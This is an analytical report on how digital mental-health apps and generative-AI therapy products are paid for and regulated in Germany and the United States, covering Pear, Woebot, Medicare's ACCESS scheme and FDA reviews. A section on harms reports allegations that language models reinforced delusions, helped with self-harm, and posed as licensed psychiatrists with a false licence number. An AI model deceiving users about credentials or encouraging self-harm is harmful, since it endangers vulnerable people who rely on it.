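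German patients activated 145,000 apps in 2022 and 695,000 in 2025, according to official figures from the insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). By the end of 2025, the insurers had spent about €400 million in total. Guaranteed payment created a market that the United States never had.

However, two-thirds of the scheme's growth in 2025 came from one weight-loss programme, Oviva Direkt, which went from 126,000 activations in 2024 to 307,000 in 2025. If Oviva earned its negotiated price of about €221 per activation, it took in roughly €68 million in 2025. The other 57 apps would have shared about €100 million, averaging less than €2 million each. Some companies have several apps, but many must be earning less than Pear's $12.7 million.

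Insurers also paid much less than makers asked. For the 40 apps with a final price, makers had first charged an average of €552, usually for 90 days. The final prices averaged €227, which is 59% less, and were between €185 and €260 almost regardless of the original price. One maker's price went from €2,077 to €248, and another's from €204 to €189. Insurers evidently valued a course of app treatment about the same, whatever the disease.

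At €227 per patient, Pear would have needed 500,000 to 600,000 activated prescriptions a year to cover its 2022 costs, depending on the exchange rate. That is nearly as many as all German apps combined had in 2025. So the German record supports both McCann's view that assured payment leads to much more use and the payers' view that the products were worth far less than their makers charged.

#### Apps that never proved a benefit

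By the end of 2025 BfArM had listed 74 apps and removed 16, seven of them in 2025. All 16 had been listed provisionally and failed to show that they improved care. *DiGA-Report 2025*, which Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) wrote for the manufacturers' association, presents this record as a success because 34 of the 50 apps whose trial period had ended, nearly 70%, won a permanent listing. The failure rate of about a third is a useful base rate for any scheme that pays first and asks for proof later.

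Insurers cannot recover what they paid in an app's first year, which came to €7.5 million for the 16 apps that failed. They are supposed to recover any overpayment from later years, but nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025. The maker of sinCephalea, a migraine app, collected €690 per course for more than three years, partly because a court put the app back on the list after BfArM removed it. The company became insolvent in February 2025, and insurers don't expect to recover most of the more than €10 million they may be owed.

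GKV-Spitzenverband, which represents the insurers that pay for digital therapeutics, wants to abolish provisional listing and makers' freedom to set their own prices in the first year. BVMed, which represents medical device makers, calls GKV-Spitzenverband's conclusions one-sided and says the debate should also consider whether some requirements on makers are opaque or very demanding.

#### Activation and marketing

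In Germany, patients activated 82% of the apps that doctors prescribed or insurers approved, compared with 57% for Pear in early 2022. German patients know that their insurer will pay, which probably explains some of the difference. But the German figure may leave out people who never sent their prescription to the insurer, which issues the activation code. In a pilot of electronic prescriptions, patients had not forwarded 80–90% of them by the end. Pear counted prescriptions as soon as a doctor wrote them, so a high percentage was harder to reach.

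The insurers also attribute part of the growth to advertising and to "prescription services", in which a maker sends customers to an online doctor who certifies their diagnosis after a short questionnaire. Oviva (2026) counters that family doctors write 95% of its prescriptions. That figure excludes the 20% of Oviva's activations that insurers approved directly, without a prescription. Family doctors were therefore behind about three-quarters of all activations, but the insurers' concern is the direct approvals. Oviva also says that one in four patients is on a repeat prescription, so some people use the programme for longer than one course.

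### Medicare's codes for mental health apps

Medicare began paying for some digital mental health devices in 2025. A clinician supplies the app and bills for it, then bills again for each month of treatment. Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* reports that seven devices were eligible at first and that the industry expected a sharp rise in use.

In the first nine months of the year, the data company Komodo Health found 446 patients and 897 visits under the new codes. One of its managers saw "a clear inflection point" in the data. The first quarter had 99 patients and 184 visits. The next two quarters averaged about 356 visits each, so use roughly doubled, which is healthy growth from a very low base. Medicare covers about 60 million older people, and fewer than one in 100,000 of them had used the codes. Komodo may have missed some claims, but the number would still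 be tiny if it had seen only a tenth of them.

Use is low partly because CMS did not set a national price. Regional contractors decide what to pay, so a clinic can buy an app for a patient without knowing how much it will be reimbursed. CMS told Healthcare Brew that it lacked "sufficient, standardized data" to set a national rate, but clinics will not generate much data until they know the price.

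### Paying for results: ACCESS and TEMPO

In July 2026 CMS began a ten-year experiment called ACCESS, which pays organisations a fixed annual amount to manage a patient's chronic condition with the help of technology. CMS (2025) said it was doing this because payment had not kept pace with this kind of care. Patients sign up voluntarily. An organisation can use software, devices, staff or a mix, and its full payment depends on whether patients improve.

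According to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, Medicare pays 80% of the annual amount and the patient owes the other 20%, which the organisation may waive. CMS pays half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until it has seen the results.

| Condition | First-year maximum | Medicare's monthly payments, total | Medicare's payment withheld | Patient's share | Maximum in later years |
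|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, prediabetes and similar | $360 | $144 | $144 | $72 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney and heart disease | $420 | $168 | $168 | $84 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | $72 | $72 | $36 | none |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $72 | $72 | $36 | $90 |

An organisation therefore earns at most $180 for a year of depression care, about a ninth of what Pear charged for 12 weeks. Even German insurers pay more than $180 for 90 days. An organisation that waives the patient's share and misses its targets might receive only $72. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the doctor who refers the patient can bill up to about $100 a year for reviewing updates, more than half the maximum for treating the depression.

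#### How the targets work

To earn full payment under ACCESS, an organisation must get at least half of its patients to every required target, which can be a healthy level or a minimum improvement from their starting point. Patients who drop out count as failures. In the pooled trials of depression and anxiety apps, 19% of participants missed the final assessment. An organisation with the same share of missing patients would need 62% of the rest to reach their targets. If it lost half its patients, as ordinary apps do within days, all the others would have to reach theirs. Pear's revenue depended on activation, but a company in ACCESS loses money when patients drop out.

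The scheme pays for improvement without checking whether the treatment caused it, and many people with depression would recover anyway. Organisations can also report a depression result up to 180 days before the year ends, and they keep the payment even if the patient later relapses. An organisation could therefore earn part of its money from natural recovery. However, the public directory of each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, may help to expose weak programmes.

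CMS has also tried to avoid paying twice. An organisation loses part of its payment if too many of its patients get a substitute service from someone else. For depression and anxiety, substitutes include services billed under the 2025 digital mental health codes. An app billed through a psychiatrist's office could therefore reduce what an ACCESS organisation earns, so the two American routes for mental health software partly compete.

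#### Who has joined

*New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) counts 160 participating organisations, while *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* (O'Reilly) counts nearly 200. Most had never served Medicare patients, according to CMS (2026). The participants include the weight-loss company Noom and Slingshot AI, which makes the Ash chatbot, as TechTarget reported. Digital health companies were divided over the payment rates, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*.

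Rock Health's *CMS math* argues that the rates push companies towards automation and away from heavy use of clinicians. The arithmetic supports this. If a clinician's time costs $100 an hour, the depression payment covers less than two hours a year, before any of the company's other costs.

CMS is expanding the scheme before it has results. Conditions joining in spring 2027 include heart failure and substance use disorders (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Pear's old market will then have a Medicare payment route, four years after the company collapsed. Private insurers with 165 million members have also pledged to adopt similar payment methods. Like Pear's covered lives, that figure is a count of people who might one day become customers. In November 2026, CMS was still writing to Medicare patients to explain what ACCESS is, according to the pharmacists'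 association (NCPA, 2026, *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*).

The FDA's companion pilot, TEMPO, lets clinicians in ACCESS prescribe certain digital devices before the FDA has cleared them, while the makers collect data on patient outcomes. A company can start earning before clearance, whereas Pear won clearance first and then spent years looking for payers. Germany's provisional listing similarly lets companies earn money before they prove a benefit, and its record suggests that perhaps a third of such products will fail to prove one. Medicare risks less money because it pays less and withholds half.

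### Why companies that sold to employers did better

Two companies that sell mainly through employers and health plans went public in 2025, two years after Pear's bankruptcy. Hinge Health, which treats back and joint pain remotely, listed in May at a value of about $2.6 billion. Omada Health, which runs programmes for diabetes and other chronic conditions, followed in June at about $1.1 billion. Hinge's value was down more than half from its 2021 private valuation of $6.2 billion, so the general fall in valuations affected it too. But its 2024 revenue was about $390 million and Omada's was about $170 million, compared with $12.7 million for Pear in its best year.

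One advantage of selling to employers is that it takes fewer decisions. A large employer signs once, and the seller can then write to thousands of staff directly. Pear needed an insurer, a doctor and a patient to agree each time. Selling to an employer also doesn't require a billing code or a Medicare ruling, and the contract can set any price both sides accept.

Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves, so they keep any savings. That favours Hinge, because remote physical therapy can replace clinic visits that employers already pay for. Employers may also buy a benefit because it helps them recruit or keep staff, even if nobody can measure its effect on health. Insurers have less reason to do that.

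This tolerance may be declining. *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds* (Gleeson, 2026) describes a survey of 321 buyers of digital health products. Most of the employers and health plans now link at least some payment to clinical or financial results. Vendors with few active users or small effects will earn less under such contracts. A company that relies on employers also can't easily reach people who are retired or out of work.

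### Who pays for generative AI

#### Consumers

The simplest way to avoid insurers is to sell a general assistant to the person who uses it. A subscription to ChatGPT or Claude typically costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is more than Medicare pays for a year of depression care under ACCESS. Somryst's $899 price had to be justified by its treatment of insomnia alone, but subscribers to a general assistant are buying help with work, study and everything else. Nobody has to decide whether the assistant treats depression or how much that is worth.

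Makers of purpose-built chatbots can't rely on this as easily, since ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well on the main measure of depression in their small trial. A separate subscription must offer something a general assistant doesn't, such as clinical oversight or better privacy. This may be why Slingshot has applied to an outcome-based Medicare scheme, although joining would mean taking on the problem that general assistants avoid.

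#### Employers

An employer can buy generative AI from two different budgets. If it buys an assistant as office software, managers have to be satisfied that it helps with work, and employees can also use it for health or personal worries at no extra charge. If it buys a chatbot as a health benefit, the chatbot competes with Hinge, Omada and Sword, and its maker increasingly has to show results to get paid in full. A forecast of "employer spending on AI" that combines these budgets would hide the difference, because strong sales of office assistants are weak evidence of demand for health chatbots.

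#### Providers

Hospitals and clinics can buy tools that save staff time, for example by drafting notes or answering routine messages. They pay from their own budgets, so no insurer has to approve the product and no patient has to activate a prescription.

The payer can still affect whether the purchase makes sense. A tool that costs $200 a month per clinician and saves ten minutes a day would free 3.3 hours over 20 working days, worth $333 at $100 an hour. The clinic gains that money only if it can fill the time with paid work or employ fewer people. Otherwise the staff have an easier day, which is a real benefit but may not protect the tool from a budget cut. Much American care is paid for by the visit or by the minute, so a tool that shortens a therapy session may also reduce the bill. Under a fixed annual payment such as ACCESS, the provider keeps the saving.

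#### Treatment paid for by insurers

Generative AI that a company sells as treatment faces nearly all of the difficulties that Pear did. It needs a billing route, evidence of how it compares with existing care and a price that payers will accept. ACCESS offers a route that Pear lacked, and some companies are building around it. Counsel Health (2026) plans to provide AI-centred care to Medicare patients from early 2027, at no cost to them. Germany also gives AI products a modest advantage. Apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt from the ceilings on what makers can charge before a negotiated price applies, but their makers must still negotiate that price.

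#### Computing costs

Generative AI also adds a cost that older apps mostly didn't have, because a model has to compute every reply. That cost depends on the model and the length of the conversation, and it changes quickly. Suppose each reply costs one cent. A patient who has four conversations a week, with seven messages in each, would cost about $15 a year, or 8% of the first-year ACCESS payment for depression. Someone who sends 50 messages a day would cost $183 a year, slightly more than the whole payment.

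Heavy users are the most expensive customers for any company that charges a flat fee, whether Medicare or the subscriber pays it. Companies can respond by limiting messages or moving people to a cheaper model, but either could make the product worse for those who rely on it most. Companies that make general assistants also have to cover the cost of free users. A lower cost per reply would ease the problem, though companies may spend the savings on larger models and longer answers.

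## Regulation and its pace

A company that sells a chatbot directly to consumers or employers does not need an insurer's approval. In the United States it usually does not need the FDA's either, provided it does not claim that the chatbot treats an illness. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and regulators judge that intention mainly from the maker's claims. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this definition to psychiatric conditions and also includes products that help patients reach mental health professionals.

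The FDA also uses "enforcement discretion", choosing not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that might count as a device. The law firm Venable (2025) expects that an app teaching skills for coping with anxiety may qualify, but that an app for a diagnosed psychiatric disorder will need review before sale.

In its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the research institute Data & Society argued that many chatbot developers deliberately present their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules. Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, told the FDA that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness chatbots, and that Ash repeatedly warns users that it can't diagnose them. But Slingshot has since joined ACCESS, the Medicare scheme that pays for improvements in patients' health. Unless the company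 uses a different product there, it will be hard to describe Ash as only a wellness tool.

The FDA has moved towards the companies' position. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has loosened some restrictions on which digital tools count as wellness products but has not changed its rules for software that counts as a device. This gives companies more reason to avoid claiming that their products are treatments.

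### The two routes for a treatment claim

The FDA uses the De Novo route for products with no equivalent on the market, and decides what evidence and safeguards each type of product needs. Makers of similar products can then use the 510(k) route, but they must meet the same conditions. For therapy apps without AI, these include software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Many other devices get through 510(k) without a clinical trial.

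The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) application within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, but the clock stops while a maker answers the agency's questions. Motivista's 510(k) took seven or eight months. Clearing MamaLift Plus, an eight-week prescription app for postpartum depression from Curio Digital Therapeutics, took 517 days, from November 2022 to April 2024. The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression* reports that in Curio's trial, 82 of 95 women using MamaLift Plus had a clinically meaningful improvement, compared with 11 of 46 using a sham app. Few apps have beaten a sham by nearly as much, so a second trial would probably find a smaller gap.

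De Novo is riskier for a small company because nobody has established what the FDA will accept. Kintsugi, a California startup, spent seven years developing software to detect depression from a person's voice. In November 2025 its chief executive told the FDA's advisers that a De Novo application was coming, and asked the FDA and Medicare to coordinate their decisions so that startups wouldn't wait so long. Hart reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that Kintsugi later shut down after failing to get clearance in time, and released most of its technology for anyone to use.

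### Why Woebot closed

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, launched Woebot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Her company, Woebot Health, later raised $123 million. The company's *Provider Woebot For Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) reports that 1.5 million people had used the chatbot. New Atlas' *Therapy shock* counts just over two million conversations. If both figures are right, the average user had one or two conversations, which would fit the steep early loss of users at other mental health apps.

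Woebot had more trial evidence than most chatbots. Its first trial, in students, found a moderate effect on depression over two weeks. The company then developed WB001, a prescription version for postpartum depression, and completed a randomised trial of it. In 2021 the FDA gave WB001 "breakthrough" status, which offers a maker more contact with the agency and priority in review (Sternberg, 2021). The status doesn't mean the FDA has found that the product works. A separate trial of a Woebot product for new mothers, reported in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues), found "modest preliminary efficacy" against depression.

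In November 2022 Woebot Health began the trial meant to support its application. Women were to use either WB001 or an educational app for eight weeks, alongside their usual treatment. The company stopped the trial in May 2023, after enrolling seven women at eight sites. The registry entry, copied in trials.co's *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, lists the reason as "Internal company decision".

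The entry rules probably made recruitment hard. A woman had to be within 92 days of giving birth, have mild to moderate depression and already be in supervised care that had been stable for four weeks. This excluded the many women with postpartum depression who get no care. Woebot recruited seven women in six months. At that rate, it would have needed about ten years to match the 141 in Curio's results, although recruitment usually speeds up after a slow start.

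Two years later, in April 2025, Woebot Health told users by email that it would retire the app on 30 June. It gave no reason at the time. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy later blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She said this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and that the FDA had offered no guidance on how to test products built on large language models.

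The abandoned trial supports the first part of Darcy's account. But the requirements could be met, since Curio won clearance for the same condition with an application it filed in the month Woebot's trial began. The FDA also did not require Woebot to close. The free consumer app had run for eight years without authorisation, and Woebot Health sold non-prescription versions to health systems by subscription.

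Woebot Health needed authorisation mainly so that it could claim to treat depression and charge accordingly. The FDA's requirements were therefore too expensive partly because the company's existing business didn't bring in enough to pay for them. The company was private and didn't publish its revenue, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. It also stopped the trial a month after Pear went bankrupt with three authorised products, when investors had good reason to doubt that clearance would lead to sales.

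Competition from general assistants probably made things worse. By 2025 anyone could discuss a bad day with ChatGPT for free, and it wasn't limited to a script. The evidence is only circumstantial, because Woebot Health didn't publish how its user numbers changed after ChatGPT appeared. Adding generative AI might not have brought people back, since users in the company's own trial were no more satisfied with the generative version.

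The most likely explanation is that Woebot earned too little as a wellness product, and that becoming a treatment looked too slow and expensive to save it. This fits with Darcy's decision to keep a team of nine to build something new that this time would stay outside the FDA's rules.

Regulation doesn't explain every closure. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems.

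### What the FDA's advisers said in November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on the widely available generative AI tools that most people were using.

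The FDA asked its advisers about an imaginary chatbot, built on a large language model, that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then asked how their views would change if the maker widened the chatbot's use.

| Version of the product | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription, adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access; test first with clinicians overseeing it |
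| Over the counter, diagnosed depression | Mild cases only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnoses and treats depression itself | Much riskier; AI could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicide risk |
| The same for several conditions | Highest risk of all |
| Children and adolescents | Large paediatric trials and constant clinician oversight; strong discomfort with unsupervised use |

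The committee also thought a waiting list might not be a suitable control, and wanted researchers to measure how often a product missed signs of danger. Therabot's trial used a waiting list, so a company that wanted to sell something like it as a treatment would probably have to run another trial.

Speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, said that evaluating such products was nearly impossible, especially for a short-staffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, wanted developers to test their own systems continually and the FDA to audit how they did it.

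### What the FDA has done since

The committee only advises. The FDA's next formal step came nine months later, on 18 August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments by 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices proposes judging risk by how much a product does on its own and how serious the results of an error would be. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative products count as devices. The FDA's paper also doesn't state how much evidence each level of risk requires. The agency is considering whether to accept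 more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away, and the FDA's record with earlier AI supports this. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and began accepting "predetermined change control plans" in 2020. In these plans, a maker sets out in advance how it will update its software, so that it doesn't have to apply again for each change. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance on the plans until December 2024. On the same timetable, it would authorise some generative products from about 2027 and finish its guidance around 2032. This is only one precedent, but it suggests that the FDA can authorise products well before it finalises the rules.

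Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August paper that the FDA had not. But *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a diabetes app from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In the app, a language model talks to the patient, and a fixed algorithm calculates changes to the insulin dose under the doctor's plan. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, which may be why the government doesn't count it as generative.

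The FDA has also let a generative therapy product reach patients without authorising it. Through TEMPO, its pilot for Medicare's ACCESS scheme, patients with depression can now have 20-minute phone sessions with Unpacked, an AI voice agent from the company Limbic. Clinicians supervise the service, which excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether products in the pilot work, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026).

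*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, describes Limbic's main study. Researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, a general language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system, which checks what goes in and out. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated Limbic's system at 4.5 on a scale of therapists' skill and the general model at 3.2. Limbic's system also scored higher than the human therapists. The study measured skill in a single session, so it doesn't show whether patients get better.

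The study also tested four models, and their quality varied much less inside Limbic's system than outside it. A maker that can show this may be able to change models without a new regulatory application. But a system that constrains weak models may also limit the gains from better ones.

### Emotional support without a treatment claim

Companies that make general assistants don't claim that their products treat anything, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. Yet OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Woebot, by comparison, took more than seven years to reach 1.5 million people in total.

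The most cautious designs thus face the most regulation. Woebot wrote its replies in advance and Limbic turns away suicidal patients, while an assistant with neither restriction is available to anyone with a phone. Regulators may still be right to ask more of a product that claims to treat depression, because patients may rely on it instead of seeing a doctor. But people also rely on products that make no such claim. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes an app whose users treated its panda character as a therapist, although it was not designed for suicide prevention.

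#### Harms and lawsuits

Researchers told the November committee that language models had reinforced people's delusions and given dangerous answers, including help with self-harm. Steptoe reports that a court in San Francisco is now handling, as a single proceeding, a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to provide information.

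These lawsuits can't be used to estimate how common harm is, because they involve only people for whom things went badly and have no control group. When more than a million people a week bring up suicide with one product, some will die whatever it replies, and others may be alive because of a reply. A court can still decide whether a particular reply was reckless, which is enough to make a company change its product.

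#### State laws

Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. These bans are easiest to enforce against companies that advertise therapy and much harder to apply when someone asks a general assistant for help with a letter and then mentions a divorce. They may therefore add to the burden on purpose-built products while doing little about most of the use that worries legislators.

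State laws also make the market less predictable. Even with FDA authorisation, the maker of a therapy chatbot might have to go to court over whether it could sell the product in Illinois.

### Forecasting authorisations and forecasting use

Shortly after the November 2025 meeting, a forecaster writing for the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) gave a fairly high probability that the FDA would authorise a generative AI device by March 2026, and thought the first would probably be a mental health chatbot. The forecaster argued that the FDA rarely convenes advisers without a pending decision, and quoted the agency's briefing papers, which said it "can anticipate some soon". The forecaster also named Woebot, whose app had closed five months earlier, as a possible maker.

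No mental health chatbot won authorisation by March. UpDoc's diabetes app had received clearance in December, but the company didn't announce it until late June. The forecast about timing was right only if UpDoc counts, and the forecast about the type of product was wrong. An advisory meeting shows that a regulator is interested in a product, but it is weak evidence of when the regulator will decide.

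Even a perfect forecast of authorisations would not have predicted well how much people used AI for mental health. No generative chatbot for this purpose was authorised in 2025, yet more than a million people a week were discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Authorisation and use had been closely linked for prescription apps, because patients couldn't get reSET until the FDA had authorised it. But people who can't get a purpose-built generative AI product can use a general one right away, so regulation can delay the authorised product by years without delaying use.

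Authorisations are still worth forecasting for other purposes. An investor in Limbic needs to know when it can sell Unpacked outside the pilot, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a therapy chatbot until the FDA has reviewed it. But someone planning for the effects of AI on mental health should forecast the use of general assistants directly, and that use depends more on the courts than on the FDA. It could fall quickly if the San Francisco lawsuits lead companies to cut emotional conversations short.

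## Human support and the work of staff

General assistants reach people without help from clinic staff. Digital therapeutics were meant to need very little help, but many of the programmes that did well in trials came with a person who answered questions, commented on exercises or got in touch when someone fell behind. Researchers call these programmes guided, and the ones that people work through alone unguided. Guided programmes cost more to run, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the benefit comes from the human support.

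### What a coach adds

In the largest comparison, human support appeared to add little. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 168 trials in adults whose diagnosis an interviewer had confirmed. After adjustment for other differences between the trials, unguided programmes did only 0.05 standard deviations worse than guided ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table gives the effect sizes against waiting lists, usual care and other inactive controls.

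| Condition | Guided | Unguided | Unguided, with no reminders or encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Insomnia | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Social anxiety | 0.88 | 0.72 | too few trials |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.77 | 0.59 | too few trials |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The last column helps explain the small gap. Harrer and colleagues counted a programme as unguided if nobody gave therapeutic support, even if participants got reminder emails or phone calls to check that they were keeping up. Programmes without any reminders or calls did noticeably worse. Everyone in these trials had also had a diagnostic interview, which may have helped. In trials of online CBT for depression where people spoke to someone before starting, the amount of later support made little difference. In trials without that contact, therapist-guided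 programmes did clearly better than the rest.

Trials that test the same product with and without a guide avoid some of these problems. Harrer and colleagues found two, both of German depression programmes that doctors can now prescribe. Compared with a waiting list, deprexis had an effect of 0.65 without a guide and 1.13 with one, so the guide added 0.48. Selfapy had an effect of 1.25 without a guide and 1.52 with one, so the guide added 0.27. The deprexis estimates are imprecise, and Harrer and colleagues rated the Selfapy trial at high risk of bias.

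The guide doesn't need to be a therapist. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* pooled six trials and found that programmes guided by people without clinical training were more effective than unguided ones, with an effect size of 0.17. In three trials that compared lay guides with clinicians, the clinicians' patients did better by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. A reasonable guess is that a coach adds about 0.2, close to a depression app's effect against a credible alternative.

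Coaches also help more people finish a program. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions* (Musiat, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies and found that full completion was 12% higher with guidance. This probably means 12 percentage points, because the paper also reports an odds ratio of about 1.65, which would raise completion from 50% to 62%. Completion varies widely between trials. In the review of lay guides, 93% of one guided group finished, compared with 81% of the unguided group. In another trial, on a telephone helpline, 17.8% finished with a guide and 15.8% without.

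Completing more sessions doesn't always improve health. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, students with a human guide completed more sessions than students with automated guidance, but their symptoms improved no more. Neither group did significantly better than students who got usual care. In *An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions*, Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found that people who completed more modules were less depressed afterwards. As with Ash, this doesn't show that the extra modules helped. They also found lower completion among people with jobs, the group that employers buy these programmes for.

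The effect of staff can disappear quickly once patients are on their own. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* (Ramadurai, Beckham and colleagues, 2022) describes a small pilot of HabitWorks, an app for patients in an intensive day programme at a psychiatric hospital. During the programme, 78.6% of patients met the target of five sessions. In the first three weeks after discharge, about a third met a target of three sessions a week, and by the fourth week almost nobody did. The second target was harder, which may explain some of the early fall but not the later drop to near zero.

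### Why the costs don't fall to zero

Suppose a lay coach costs $35 an hour and spends 15 minutes a week with each patient for eight weeks. Coaching then costs $70 per patient, or 39% of the most that Medicare's ACCESS scheme pays for a year of depression care. If coaching raises completion by 12 percentage points, each extra person who finishes costs about $580 in coaching. This figure would be lower if coaches stopped calling people who had given up.

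Software costs per patient fall as a company grows, but coaching costs per patient hardly change. If each patient needs two hours of coaching, 100,000 patients would require about 130 full-time coaches, and a million would require about 1,300. A company could still make money this way, as physical therapy companies such as Sword try to, but not at the margins of a software company.

Forecasts go wrong when they combine the results of guided programmes with the costs of unguided ones. This is an easy mistake because many of the pooled results that supporters of digital therapeutics cite come mostly from guided programmes.

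### What clinicians had to do for Pear

Pear's business plan left most of the human work to clinics, so Pear did not have to pay for it. Tai and colleagues describe clinicians who prescribed the addiction apps and continued to support patients, and counsellors who used Pear's platform to review patients' progress and talk through cravings. Pear acknowledged that this contact mattered but presented the software as the part that treated the disease.

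Clinic staff had the new tasks of spotting suitable patients, explaining the app, writing the prescription and helping patients get started. They then had to check a dashboard between appointments and bring up what they saw at the next one.

In 2021 about 550 clinicians wrote Pear's 14,000 prescriptions, and patients activated about half of them, so the average prescriber had about 13 patients a year who started an app. On a 12-week programme, that is about three patients at any one time, even if none gave up early. Clinicians are unlikely to make a dashboard with three patients part of their routine, and learning the system is hard to justify for so few. Some clinics will have had many more, since Pear's customers included large addiction treatment chains, so others had fewer than three.

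Recruiting prescribers was also expensive. Pear Therapeutics spent $67.6 million on selling and administration in 2021, or about $123,000 per prescriber, while product sales were about $6,800 per prescriber. Some of that spending went on the merger and on building a sales force for later years, but even a tenth of the total would have exceeded sales.

Payment for the extra work came late. The American Medical Association had agreed on billing codes for monitoring patients' digital CBT, but Pear expected them to take effect only in January 2023, which turned out to be three months before it went bankrupt. In March 2022 Pear made its dashboard available inside Epic, the patient record system that many American hospitals use. Each clinic still had to install it, and at first it covered only the addiction apps.

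Tai and colleagues suggest that established providers may also distrust treatments they did not develop. No one has measured how much each of these obstacles mattered. Uncertain payment was probably the largest, because German doctors prescribed apps in far greater numbers once insurers had to pay. For Somryst, Pear largely bypassed patients' usual doctors by advertising to people with insomnia and sending them to online clinicians who could prescribe it. Pear therefore did not have to persuade thousands of family doctors, but it had to pay for the advertising.

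### AI that writes clinicians' notes

The same clinics have taken up AI scribes much more readily. A scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record, which the doctor checks and signs. The patient doesn't have to install or keep using anything. The doctor has to produce a note anyway, so the scribe replaces a task, whereas Pear's dashboard added one.

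*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to join a control group that worked as usual. According to computer logs, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

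Another randomised trial, at the University of Wisconsin, used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but in a random order. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, 66 clinicians started in three waves over 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a time saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, roughly enough for one more short appointment if the clinic chooses to use it that way.

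These savings are far below what AI scribes achieved in simulated appointments. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of primary care providers' appointment time without a scribe and 11.2% with one. This 69% fall is about seven times the saving with Nabla at UCLA.

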